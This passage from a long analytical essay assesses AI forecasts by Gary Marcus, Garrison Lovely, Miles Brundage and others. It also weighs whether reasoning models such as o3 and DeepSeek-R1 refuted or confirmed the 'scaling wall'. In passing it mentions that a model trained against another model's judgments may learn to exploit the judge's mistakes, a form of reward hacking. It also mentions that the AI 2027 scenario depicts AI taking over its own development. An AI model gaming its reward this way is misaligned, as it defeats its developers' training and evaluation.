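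The forecast about profits has held up best. OpenAI's operating losses have grown along with its revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit in one quarter and a loss in the next. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had made an "adjusted" profit in the third quarter, but Mint noted that the company had not said which costs it left out. The filing then showed an operating loss for that quarter. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

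(Anthropic's net loss was far larger, about $104 billion over nine months. Most of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar liabilities, so the operating results are a better guide to the business.)

Chipmakers did make large profits. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). This is consistent with Marcus's prediction that the cost of chips would keep the companies that make models from profiting.

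The bubble, if it is one, had not burst by November 20, 2026. Anthropic had gone public the day before and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). According to the Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), investors had grown skeptical in the preceding weeks that returns would justify the spending and the debt.

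Marcus used "quickly" to describe how fast the bubble might burst after investors changed their minds, and he did not say when they would. Two years without a crash therefore do not contradict his prediction, and a longer boom would not either.

### One vague forecast, two fair rules

The forecast about Nvidia shows how much depends on the rule for judging it. Marcus wrote that the company "might take a hit". Suppose that two people agree to ignore the "might" and to allow one year, but each proposes a different test:

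- **Share price:** the forecast comes true if Nvidia's shares lose at least a quarter of their value at any point in the year.
- **Revenue:** the forecast comes true if Nvidia's revenue is lower at the end of the year than at the start.

Marcus was right within five months by the share-price rule. He noted in April that Nvidia was down by a third so far that year, far more than the stock market as a whole (Marcus, 2025, *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*).

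Marcus was wrong by the revenue rule. Nvidia's revenue rose 62%, from $35.1 billion in the quarter ending October 2024 to $57.0 billion in the same quarter of 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). The failure is clearer over a longer period. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter ending July 2026 and $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October, more than three times the figure when he made his forecast.

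Both rules are fair readings of Marcus's prediction. The share-price rule is closer to his words, because he was writing about Nvidia's valuation. But he also gave a reason, which was that people would realize the valuation rested on a false premise. Shares can fall for other reasons, and in the same April post he wrote that President Trump's tariffs had devastated the global economy. The revenue rule avoids this problem by measuring whether demand for chips weakened, as it should have if customers had stopped believing in larger models. Anyone who chooses between the rules after seeing the results can decide whether Marcus was right.

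### Marcus's yearly lists

Marcus also publishes predictions for each year and scores them himself. In March 2024 he posted seven on X, including a price war, little or no moat, modest profits and no robust solution to hallucinations. In *Review of past predictions*, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced in December 2024 but not yet released. He counted the absence of GPT-5 as a correct prediction, but someone who thought o1 and o3 were as big an advance as people had expected from GPT-5 would score that prediction differently.

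He admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", since he had not been sure that OpenAI would get another large round of funding, let alone at a valuation above $150 billion. He also wrote that he had overstated how disillusioned people would be with AI in 2024, and that AI-generated misinformation had so far done less harm than he feared.

In the same post, Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, seventeen with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct.

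That score is plausible but less impressive than it sounds. At least nine of the seventeen are predictions that something will "continue", such as hallucinations, reasoning errors, copyright lawsuits, light regulation in the United States, and modest or nonexistent profits. Another is that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Most years resemble the year before, so predictions like these usually come true. They had some value in 2025 because prominent people were predicting the opposite. In April 2024, Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus describes his offer to bet against this and an investor's offer to raise the stake to $10 million.

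Marcus gave no similar count for the eight predictions he was less sure of. He had written with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be the year" in which the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from more than $150 billion in the funding round he mentioned to $852 billion in March 2026, so this prediction failed, although he had hedged it with "could well be". He also predicted with medium confidence that neurosymbolic AI would become much more prominent, but did not say how to measure this. He later wrote that it was "starting to rise".

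Marcus suggested, with low confidence, that there might still be no "GPT-5 level" model by the end of 2025, by which he meant a model that the community agreed was a huge leap in every area. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 that August. In November, forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus still put the chance that a model would meet his description at only 75% (*Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*). The remaining doubt was about what "GPT-5 level" meant.

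His list for 2026 is shorter. Several of its predictions can already be judged, at least in part:

- Marcus predicted that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. This depends on the definition. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, disputed an essay in Nature that claimed AGI was already here. They argued that high scores on particular tasks do not amount to flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that AGI had arrived, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) notes that he would have accepted an AI agent that built a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.
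- He predicted that a backlash would make AI an issue in the midterm elections for the first time. This held. The Korea Times wrote that AI had "arguably helped" bring about a Democratic wave of candidates skeptical of data centers.
- He predicted that people would remember 2025 as "the year of the peak bubble", while allowing that valuations "may go up before they fall". They did go up. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and about $2 trillion in November. If the peak means the highest prices, it was not in 2025. If it means the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence, which Marcus also mentioned, only hindsight can settle it.

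Marcus's last prediction was that his list would prove less accurate than the previous year's, because the field had become less stagnant and more open to new ideas.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's most precise forecast is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had spent six years at OpenAI. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024, two months after Brundage left the company. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

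Four of the tasks are ones the two men might expect of ordinary adults:

- Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
- Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, including things the text only implies.
- Write short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in The New York Times, without obvious hallucinations.
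- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.

Two require the skill of a human expert:

- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert. Gluing existing code together does not count.

The other four would challenge the most capable people:

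- Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement.
- Write Oscar-caliber screenplays on the same condition.
- Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", again on that condition.
- Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A later clarification narrowed the last task. The AI must convert all the proofs in twenty papers from different areas of mathematics. The proofs may use only theorems and definitions that are already in computer-readable libraries or can be traced back to them with limited extra reading.

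Both men must agree on the judges, who have broad discretion. A company may adapt a system to each task, but not build ten unrelated systems. The judges should ask what is technically feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. They can therefore count a task that no company has attempted. Tasks that require physical action, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, don't count.

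The loser donates to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. The bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he puts his chance of winning, p, at about 91% or higher, since 2,000p must be at least 20,000(1 − p). It is worthwhile for Marcus if he puts Brundage's chance anywhere below that, so we can infer a lot about Brundage's confidence from the odds but very little about Marcus's. Both men later promised to donate their own sums whoever won, so the outcome affects only the choice of charity.

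To reach the eight-task threshold, AI would have to do at least two of the four hardest tasks, even if it did all six of the easier ones. Converting proofs could be one, but the other would have to be a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery.

Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025 and 85.5% that November. But they also gave AI a 90% chance of converting proofs before 2030 and a 99% chance of answering questions about novels. Their doubts were therefore mainly about the deadline and the hardest tasks.

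Marcus had predicted with high confidence that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of forecasts, concluded that he was right and that AI could perhaps do the reading task. In July 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that AI had solved a century-old problem. That brings the discovery task closer, but solving a famous problem does not necessarily shift a paradigm.

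The bet has thirteen months left, and it tests for AGI rather than for a slowdown. Marcus would still win if AI could do seven of the ten tasks, even though that would be an enormous improvement.

### Lovely's forecast of a smaller jump

In June 2024, five months before the news reports, Garrison Lovely predicted that the jump to the next generation of language models would not be "nearly as big as the jump from GPT-3/3.5 to 4", as quoted in the Obsolete Newsletter. He gave five reasons. Models had improved only marginally since GPT-4, and he had heard rumors from people in the labs. Good training data was running out. There might be limits to what models could learn from predicting words and from human ratings of their answers. Many popular benchmarks did not measure what people care about, so the next models might score higher without being much more useful.

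Lovely's forecast held for Orion, judging by what OpenAI employees told The Information. He had no access to the model when he wrote, so this is a better prediction than any made after November 9. It has the usual weaknesses of no deadline and no measure of a jump, and readers who treat reasoning models as the next generation may disagree that it held. Lovely had allowed for that possibility, writing that reinforcement learning with self-play "may totally work".

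He also listed four things he expected if deep learning hit a wall:

- **Investment in AI companies would collapse.** It grew instead. In March 2026 OpenAI alone raised $122 billion.
- **Skeptics would be triumphant.** Marcus published *CONFIRMED* on the day of the first report.
- **People would have less appetite for regulation.** The midterms suggest that many American voters wanted more restraint on the industry, at least on its data centers.
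- **People would expect AGI later.** Opinion went both ways. Marcus thought the mood had shifted toward longer timelines during 2025, but in 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected AGI "within the next couple years".

These outcomes do not show that Lovely reasoned badly, because his predictions depended on AI hitting a wall, and by November he did not think it had. If he was right, nobody should have expected investment to collapse. The exception is the triumph of the skeptics, which happened even though AI had not hit a wall.

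### People who expected rapid progress

Those who expected AI to keep advancing quickly made more precise forecasts than most skeptics, and many of those forecasts were wrong. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marked this false "in the relevant sense" and objected to counting lines of code. Anthropic later told investors in a filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. On that evidence, Amodei's prediction came true for his own company about a year late. The filing doesn't show whether it came true for all software, if that is what he meant by "the code".

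The same review rated Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities made the forecast hard to judge. Musk then said AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive in 2025 and would "for sure" in 2026. Brundage thought AI would become capable in 2025 of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. The review rated that forecast as probably wrong.

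Eric Schmidt, who had seen no sign in 2024 that scaling was failing, did better. In 2025 he thought it likely that "world-class mathematicians" based on AI would emerge within a year. The result Roytburg reported suggests he was at least close, although solving one problem doesn't make an AI a world-class mathematician.

*AI 2027*, a scenario released by a group of forecasters in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development within a few years. In February 2026, AI Futures, the organization behind the scenario, estimated that actual progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, according to a reader's comment on its blog. That is slower than the scenario predicted, but someone who expected a wall would still call it rapid progress.

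*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it checked had overestimated AI. It warned of a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the next year or two usually expect a lot from AI. The misses are therefore better evidence that these forecasters were too optimistic than that progress slowed.

Skeptics later made predictions with dates, too. François Chollet, asked about the AI bubble, suggested that it might burst in 2026 and added, "What cannot go on forever eventually stops." Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in 2025 that language models would not remain at the leading edge of AI for more than a decade. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the essayist Freddie deBoer insisted that people should show what AI does now instead of saying what it will do. He would have preferred not to make a prediction,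 but he offered a three-year wager because, he wrote, nobody would take skepticism seriously otherwise.

### The predictions side by side

The table gives the position on November 20, 2026. Where the wording allows more than one test, the third column says so.

| Author and date | Prediction | Can it be scored? | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | Roughly | About the end of 2025 | Failed |
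| Lovely, June 2024 | A smaller jump than GPT-3/3.5 to GPT-4 | Partly; no measure | None | Held for Orion |
| Marcus, Nov. 2024 | Language models "will become a commodity" | Partly | None | Mixed |
| Marcus, Nov. 2024 | Price wars "will keep revenue low" | Yes | None | Prices fell, but revenue soared |
| Marcus, Nov. 2024 | "Profits will be elusive" | Yes | None | Held so far |
| Marcus, Nov. 2024 | The bubble "may burst quickly" | No; hedged | None | Has not burst |
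| Marcus, Nov. 2024 | Nvidia "might take a hit" | No; hedged | None | Depends on the rule |
| Brundage, Dec. 2024 | AI can do eight of the ten tasks | Yes, by judges | End of 2027 | Open |
| Marcus, for 2025 | No system does more than four of the tasks | Yes | End of 2025 | Held |
| Marcus, for 2025 | Valuations "could well" start to fall | Partly; hedged | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | Only if "the code" is clear | Sept. 2025 | Failed; true of Anthropic a year later |
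| Brundage, 2025 | AI able to cause a very serious incident | Partly | End of 2025 | Probably failed |
| Schmidt, 2025 | "World-class" AI mathematicians | Partly | About a year | Close, at least |
| Chollet, 2025 | The bubble bursts | Partly; tentative | End of 2026 | Not yet |
| Sutton, 2025 | Language models lose their place at the leading edge | Partly | About 2035 | Open |
| Marcus, for 2026 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Only with an agreed definition | End of 2027 | Open |
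| Marcus, for 2026 | 2025 was the peak of the bubble | Depends on "peak" | None | Prices kept rising |
| Marcus, for 2026 | AI becomes an issue in the midterms | Yes | Nov. 2026 | Held |
| Brockman, 2026 | AGI "within the next couple years" | Only with an agreed definition | About 2028 | Open |

Marcus's predictions that known problems would persist held up well, but his predictions about how investors and customers would respond did not. In November 2024 he reasoned that technical limits would lead to weak businesses, but customers bought far more of these models than he expected, despite their unreliability.

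## Did reasoning models refute the wall or confirm it?

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that did much better than o1 on several hard tests. The announcement came six weeks after The Information's first report and on the same day as the Wall Street Journal's report on Orion's delays. Over the next seven months, some people cited o3 and similar models as proof that there was no wall, while Marcus cited them as proof that he had been right about it.

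### What o3 scored, and what it cost

Most of the attention went to o3's score on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that Chollet created. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models had done badly on them. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet's post for ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gave o1's best score as 32% and the record before o3 as 53%. The researcher Jeremy Berman set that record by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a code interpreter and a search method modeled on evolution.

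ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of computing on 100 tasks that it does not publish.

| Setting | Attempts per task | Score | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

These cost estimates are rough, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, and ARC Prize later revised them using the prices of other OpenAI models. On the day of the announcement, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) quoted $6,677 for 400 public tasks, or about $17 each. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a task. The high setting used about 172 times as much computing as the low one and scored 12 percentage points higher.

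Both sides could quote Chollet's post about the result. He called it "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about what AI could do. If so, the claim that progress had stalled was wrong. But he also wrote that nobody could have achieved these scores by giving GPT-4 more compute, and that simply scaling up the methods of 2019 to 2023 was not enough.

The next day, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, Marcus called the best results "truly impressive" but pointed out that OpenAI had chosen what to show and had not let the public try the model. The demonstration covered mathematics, coding and puzzles, where developers can create large numbers of practice problems in advance. He saw no evidence that o3 would be reliable in more open-ended work. He also cited an estimate that the most accurate version cost about 1,000 times as much as paying people to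 solve the puzzles. ARC Prize's current figures put that ratio at about 900 for the high setting and five for the low one.

Marcus made a stronger objection in his follow-up, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of ARC-AGI's public training tasks. The rules allowed this, but he complained that viewers of the video could easily have thought o3 took the test without practice, as a person would. Nobody had published a score for a version of o3 that hadn't trained on those tasks, and Marcus said Chollet agreed that such a score would have been useful.

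OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported much lower scores than in the December demo, 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, wrote that he was getting "Theranos vibes", a reference to the company that faked its blood tests. He added that, if the measures were the same, an MIT group had already scored higher in November 2024, at 61%.

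The comparison with Theranos goes too far. OpenAI confirmed that the April model was different from the one it had shown in December, tuned for chat and with less computing power available, so the new test did not repeat the old one. Still, customers could not buy the December model, and Marcus had been right to ask people to wait.

The April test also provided part of the missing comparison. OpenAI had not directly trained the released model on ARC-AGI, although its training data probably included some of the public puzzles. The model scored 53%, compared with 32% for o1 and 5% for GPT-4o, so training on the test is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

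In March 2025, ARC Prize introduced a harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored about 3% on it, while *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the average for ordinary people as 60%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% in a public contest on the new version later that year. It describes the year's main theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to a single task. Marcus's objection about cost was fair in 2024, but it no longer held once ARC Prize verified a score of 98% on the original test by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a task, a fiftieth of o3's estimated cost at the low setting.

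### What R1 added

Outsiders could only guess how o3 worked. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, along with a description of its training. R1 closely matched o1 in mathematics and cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters. In their first experiment, called R1-Zero, they improved it through reinforcement learning alone:

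1. The model wrote 16 answers to each question.
2. Fixed rules checked the answers, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or running a program on test cases.
3. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 rounds of this training. The model also learned to write longer answers and check its own work without being shown how. Chollet had supposed that o3 depended on human-written examples of reasoning. R1-Zero did not need them, so their shortage in pretraining text was less of an obstacle than it had seemed.

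The finished R1 had further training to make its output more readable and helpful, and scored 79.8% on AIME. But it answered only 30.1% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and Guo and colleagues wrote that it was not hugely better than their earlier model at software engineering. They also explained why the method might not work for every kind of task. No simple rule can determine whether an essay is good, and if another model judges it, the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

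OpenAI's o1 had similar strengths and weaknesses. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor found large improvements over GPT-4o on mathematics, physics and law-school admission exams, smaller ones in biology and econometrics, and almost none in English.

Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27, as R1 became widely known. The usual explanation was that companies might now be able to build good models with fewer chips. That is almost the reverse of the claim that AI had hit a wall, though investors who believed that claim might have sold because of it.

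### How the press changed the question

In November, The Decoder put "LLM scaling hits a wall" in a headline. In January, it reported that researchers remained divided (The Decoder, 2025). It quoted Chollet's view that someone who truly understood intelligence could build AGI for a million dollars in training costs. It also quoted Toby Pohlen, a founding member of xAI, who said DeepMind had once shared the view that massive scale was unnecessary, until the evidence repeatedly suggested otherwise. The site's own concern had shifted from pretraining to the high costs of o3, which it worried were "trading one scaling challenge for another" and might lead to a market correction.

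New Scientist's *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* presented the slower progress of 2024 as background and contrasted o3's score with it. It also reported that many low-compute entries to the ARC contest had scored above 81%. ARC Prize had written that such entries could score 81% when combined in a large ensemble. The magazine's version makes o3's result look less unusual than it was.

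After the April test, The Decoder ran the headline *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, which suggested that the December test had measured how close o3 was to AGI. Chollet had said that passing the December test would not amount to AGI.

### Marcus's case in February

Marcus argued in three articles that February that events had vindicated him. He published the first, *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, on his birthday, "because there is no sweeter gift than vindication". He accepted that test-time compute was working to some degree, at least for a while, but argued that the need for it confirmed the claim in his 2022 essay that language models alone would not be enough. He said GPT-4 had been the last model to improve at nearly everything, and that reasoning models were better mainly at mathematics and coding.

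Marcus also wrote that the new systems still failed where he had expected. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, had apparently invented figures for a paper on tariffs. The chemist Derek Lowe found its mistakes hard to notice because it stated everything with the same confidence. But Marcus conceded that his 2022 essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work".

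In the third article, written for Fortune, Marcus attributed the uneven gains to developers' ability to generate huge amounts of verified training data in mathematics and coding, but not for "the complexities of the open-ended real world". DeepSeek's researchers had said much the same about tasks without reliable rewards, so this part of his case was strong.

Other evidence in the article was weaker. He included the failure of the Humane AI Pin, a wearable gadget, among the "cracks in the scaling edifice", although one product's failure is little evidence about scaling. He also pointed out that Grok 3 still invented an earthquake in Montana and mislabeled the parts of a bicycle, even though xAI had given it fifteen times the compute of Grok 2. On the 2020 curve, fifteen times the compute cuts the loss by only about 13%, so errors like these should still be expected.

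The need for new techniques counts against people who had said that larger pretraining runs would be enough to reach AGI. It is weaker support for the pretraining claim, because a company may adopt a new method that yields larger gains even if the old one still works as predicted. It does not support the progress claim, since anyone who read in November that AI development had "hit a ceiling" would not have expected o3 or R1 so soon. Marcus could reply that he had never said progress would stop, though many headlines had said it would.

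### What the 2022 essay asked for

Marcus also argued that the new models were partly neurosymbolic, an approach he had recommended in 2022. He cited R1's "rule-based reward system" as an example.

Marcus's Nautilus essay suggests a stricter standard for what counts as a hybrid. He called AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a hybrid because it used a traditional search through possible moves alongside a neural network. R1's rules grade its network's answers during training, but when a user asks a question, the network produces the answer alone.

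In his 2022 essay, Marcus had also credited deep learning with mastering Pong and Breakout, and mentioned symbolic help only for Go and chess. Like R1, programs that learn Breakout train on a reward that comes from fixed rules, in their case the game's score. If such a reward makes R1 neurosymbolic, the Breakout programs were neurosymbolic too, and Marcus should not have counted them as successes for deep learning.

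His argument works better for systems that use tools. In the essay, he praised symbolic methods for doing arithmetic reliably and searching large databases, and a model that runs a Python program or queries a search engine gets that kind of help. R1 could not use tools, and neither could o1 in ChatGPT in December 2024. Deep Research and the o3 that OpenAI released in April could. A speaker at a World Science Festival event later argued more generally that most recent progress had come from the "harness", the ordinary software around a model, and that this harness "is really symbolic AI".

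| Feature | The 2022 essay | The new systems |
|---|---|---|
| A method other than more data and larger models | Called for one | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning fit this |
| Rules that grade answers during training | Did not count them as symbolic help in Breakout | R1 uses them |
| Symbolic search beside the network | Counted it as hybrid in AlphaGo | R1 has none; OpenAI has not fully explained o3 |
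| Running code and querying databases | Praised symbolic methods for this | Tool-using systems fit; R1 does not |
| Reasoning that people can inspect | Hoped hybrids would provide it | Models write out steps, but the network remains a black box |
| A very large neural network trained on text | Doubted that scaling it would bring comprehension | Every one of these systems depends on it |

The essay was right that developers would need more than pretraining, and it partly anticipated tool use. It did not propose training a large neural network by trial and error until it reasoned better, the change that made R1 possible. If every model that can run a program counts as neurosymbolic, the term covers most of the industry, including companies that never accepted Marcus's criticism.

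Mathematics soon gave a clearer test. In April, Marcus quoted a study by Mahdavi and colleagues that found language models fell far short on Olympiad-level problems and often failed to tell sound reasoning from flawed. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The year before, Google DeepMind had earned a silver-medal score with a hybrid that wrote its proofs in a formal language for a computer to check. The 2025 models, which wrote their proofs in ordinary English, did better with less symbolic machinery.

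### Old questions, new model

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, made a simpler objection that February. Marcus had just asked ChatGPT a series of questions, found mistakes and presented belief in AGI as an example of "the madness of crowds". But he had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Todd put the same questions to o1, which cost $20 a month.

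GPT-4o had left several states out of a table of US populations and incomes. o1 listed all fifty and added a column for population density. It also correctly gave the number of vowels in each state's name when Todd asked, though Marcus had asked about Canadian provinces. Todd objected, as Alexander and Newton had about earlier models, that newer models soon overcame most of the failures Marcus listed.

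Todd showed that Marcus had judged the field by a nine-month-old model, but he did not show that o1 was reliable. He tried each question once, did not check all the figures, and admitted that some were probably wrong. He also agreed with Marcus that AI agents did not yet work well.

Todd concluded that scaling "clearly" had not run out yet. His experiment doesn't show that for pretraining, since o1's advantage came from reinforcement learning and longer answers. It does count against a strong version of the limits claim. As Todd noted, o1 is still a language model, so at least some of the errors Marcus had listed could be fixed without a fundamentally different kind of system.

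### GPT-4.5

The argument about pretraining centered on Orion. Altman said on February 12 that OpenAI would release it as GPT-4.5, and Marcus (2025) responded before the model came out, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*. He reasoned that the company would have called Orion GPT-5 if it had been good enough, and inferred that it had probably "never met the expectations so-called scaling laws had implied". He added that "the death of pure scaling is not the death of AI", so he was again making the pretraining claim, not the progress claim.

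The name GPT-4.5 is reasonable evidence that Orion fell short of OpenAI's hopes. OpenAI did not publish the model's loss when it released GPT-4.5 two weeks later, so it remained unknown whether Orion also fell short of the scaling law's prediction.

In test results published by OpenAI, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. On SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%, GPT-4o 38.2% and o3-mini 15%. The larger pretraining run had produced a model that knew much more, but reinforcement learning had improved mathematics far more, and at a lower price. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, fifteen times as much as for GPT-4o.

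Marcus called GPT-4.5 a "nothing burger". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, told the newsletter Big Technology that it showed the company could continue to scale. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the GPT version number had taken about ten times the pretraining compute, and that GPT-4.5 was a little better at everything in ways that were hard to point to. Gwern had predicted something close to this in November for a tenfold increase.

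These readings conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o, but not by enough for most customers to pay its price. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API, and it did so in July. The withdrawal supports the cost claim for this one model more clearly than it supports the pretraining claim.

That April, Meta released the first of its Llama 4 models, and Marcus quoted the machine-learning author Andriy Burkov's conclusion that "model and data size scaling are over". Burkov argued that 30 trillion tokens and 2 trillion parameters did not make a model without reasoning better than smaller reasoning models. But these models differed in both size and reasoning training, so the comparison cannot show what the extra size added.

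### The limits of longer reasoning

Reasoning models could replace the gains from pretraining only if inference scaling kept working as compute increased. Some early experiments suggested that it might not.

*Inference Scaling fLaws*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, studies a method in which a model keeps producing solutions until a checker accepts one. According to their summary, performance on realistic coding tasks can peak and begin to fall after about ten attempts if the checker is slightly unreliable.

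Suppose a model writes a correct program 20% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program but also 5% of the wrong ones. For every 100 attempts, the tests accept 20 correct programs and 4 wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct 83% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. On a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts are correct, an accepted program is correct just 17% of the time. Once the easy problems have accepted programs, further attempts go mostly to hard ones, and more of the newly accepted programs are wrong. This result applies to repeated attempts, so a model that reasons once at length may not have the same problem.

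The same authors had also tested models on CORE-Bench, which asks an AI agent to reproduce the results of research papers by running their code. The best agent scored 24% with the reasoning model o1-mini and 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. The limit of $4 per task may have hurt models that use more tokens, but o1-preview scored only 10% on a small sample with a $10 limit.

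Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor thought the causes were fixable. Developers had written the agent software for non-reasoning models, and as far as they knew, nobody had trained reasoning models to use tools and learn from the results. They were proved right in December 2025, when Kapoor declared CORE-Bench solved after Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced nearly all the papers. The agent software made a large difference, since Opus 4.5 did much worse with the benchmark's original agent.

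In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord raised a problem that is harder to fix. He returned to OpenAI's chart of o1's mathematics scores and estimated that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute when the model was answering, but about 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they had spent so little on reinforcement learning. Once it takes up a large share of their budgets, another hundredfold increase is as hard as it is for pretraining. Ord's estimate comes from one chart of an early model, and better methods could change it.

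### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which skeptics quickly cited as evidence for the limits claim. The researchers tested reasoning models, including R1 and a version of Claude, on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs take 7 moves, 8 take 255 and 15 take 32,767.

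On easy versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium versions, but beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that level, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

Marcus asked in a post whether the result was a knockout blow for language models, and noted that a bright seven-year-old could learn the puzzle. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, a post on a personal blog, Graham called the result "the ultimate evidence" and wrote that AI had failed at the puzzle, but did not mention that the models could solve the smaller towers.

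Critics soon found problems with the design. Alex Lawsen, in a reply he later described as partly a joke, pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, a river crossing, had no solution, so the models were bound to fail them. He also argued that solutions for the longest towers needed more text than the models could produce, and that the models did well when he asked for a short program to print the moves.

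The complaint about the river puzzle is correct. The complaint about length explains failures on very tall towers but not on towers of about eight discs, where the models were already struggling and the full answer is only 255 moves. Even there, the sudden collapse may be less dramatic than it looks, because Apple counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single bad move. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve a 5-disc tower 73% of the time and an 8-disc tower only 8% of the time. The strict scoring would not explain the paper's most interesting result, that the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

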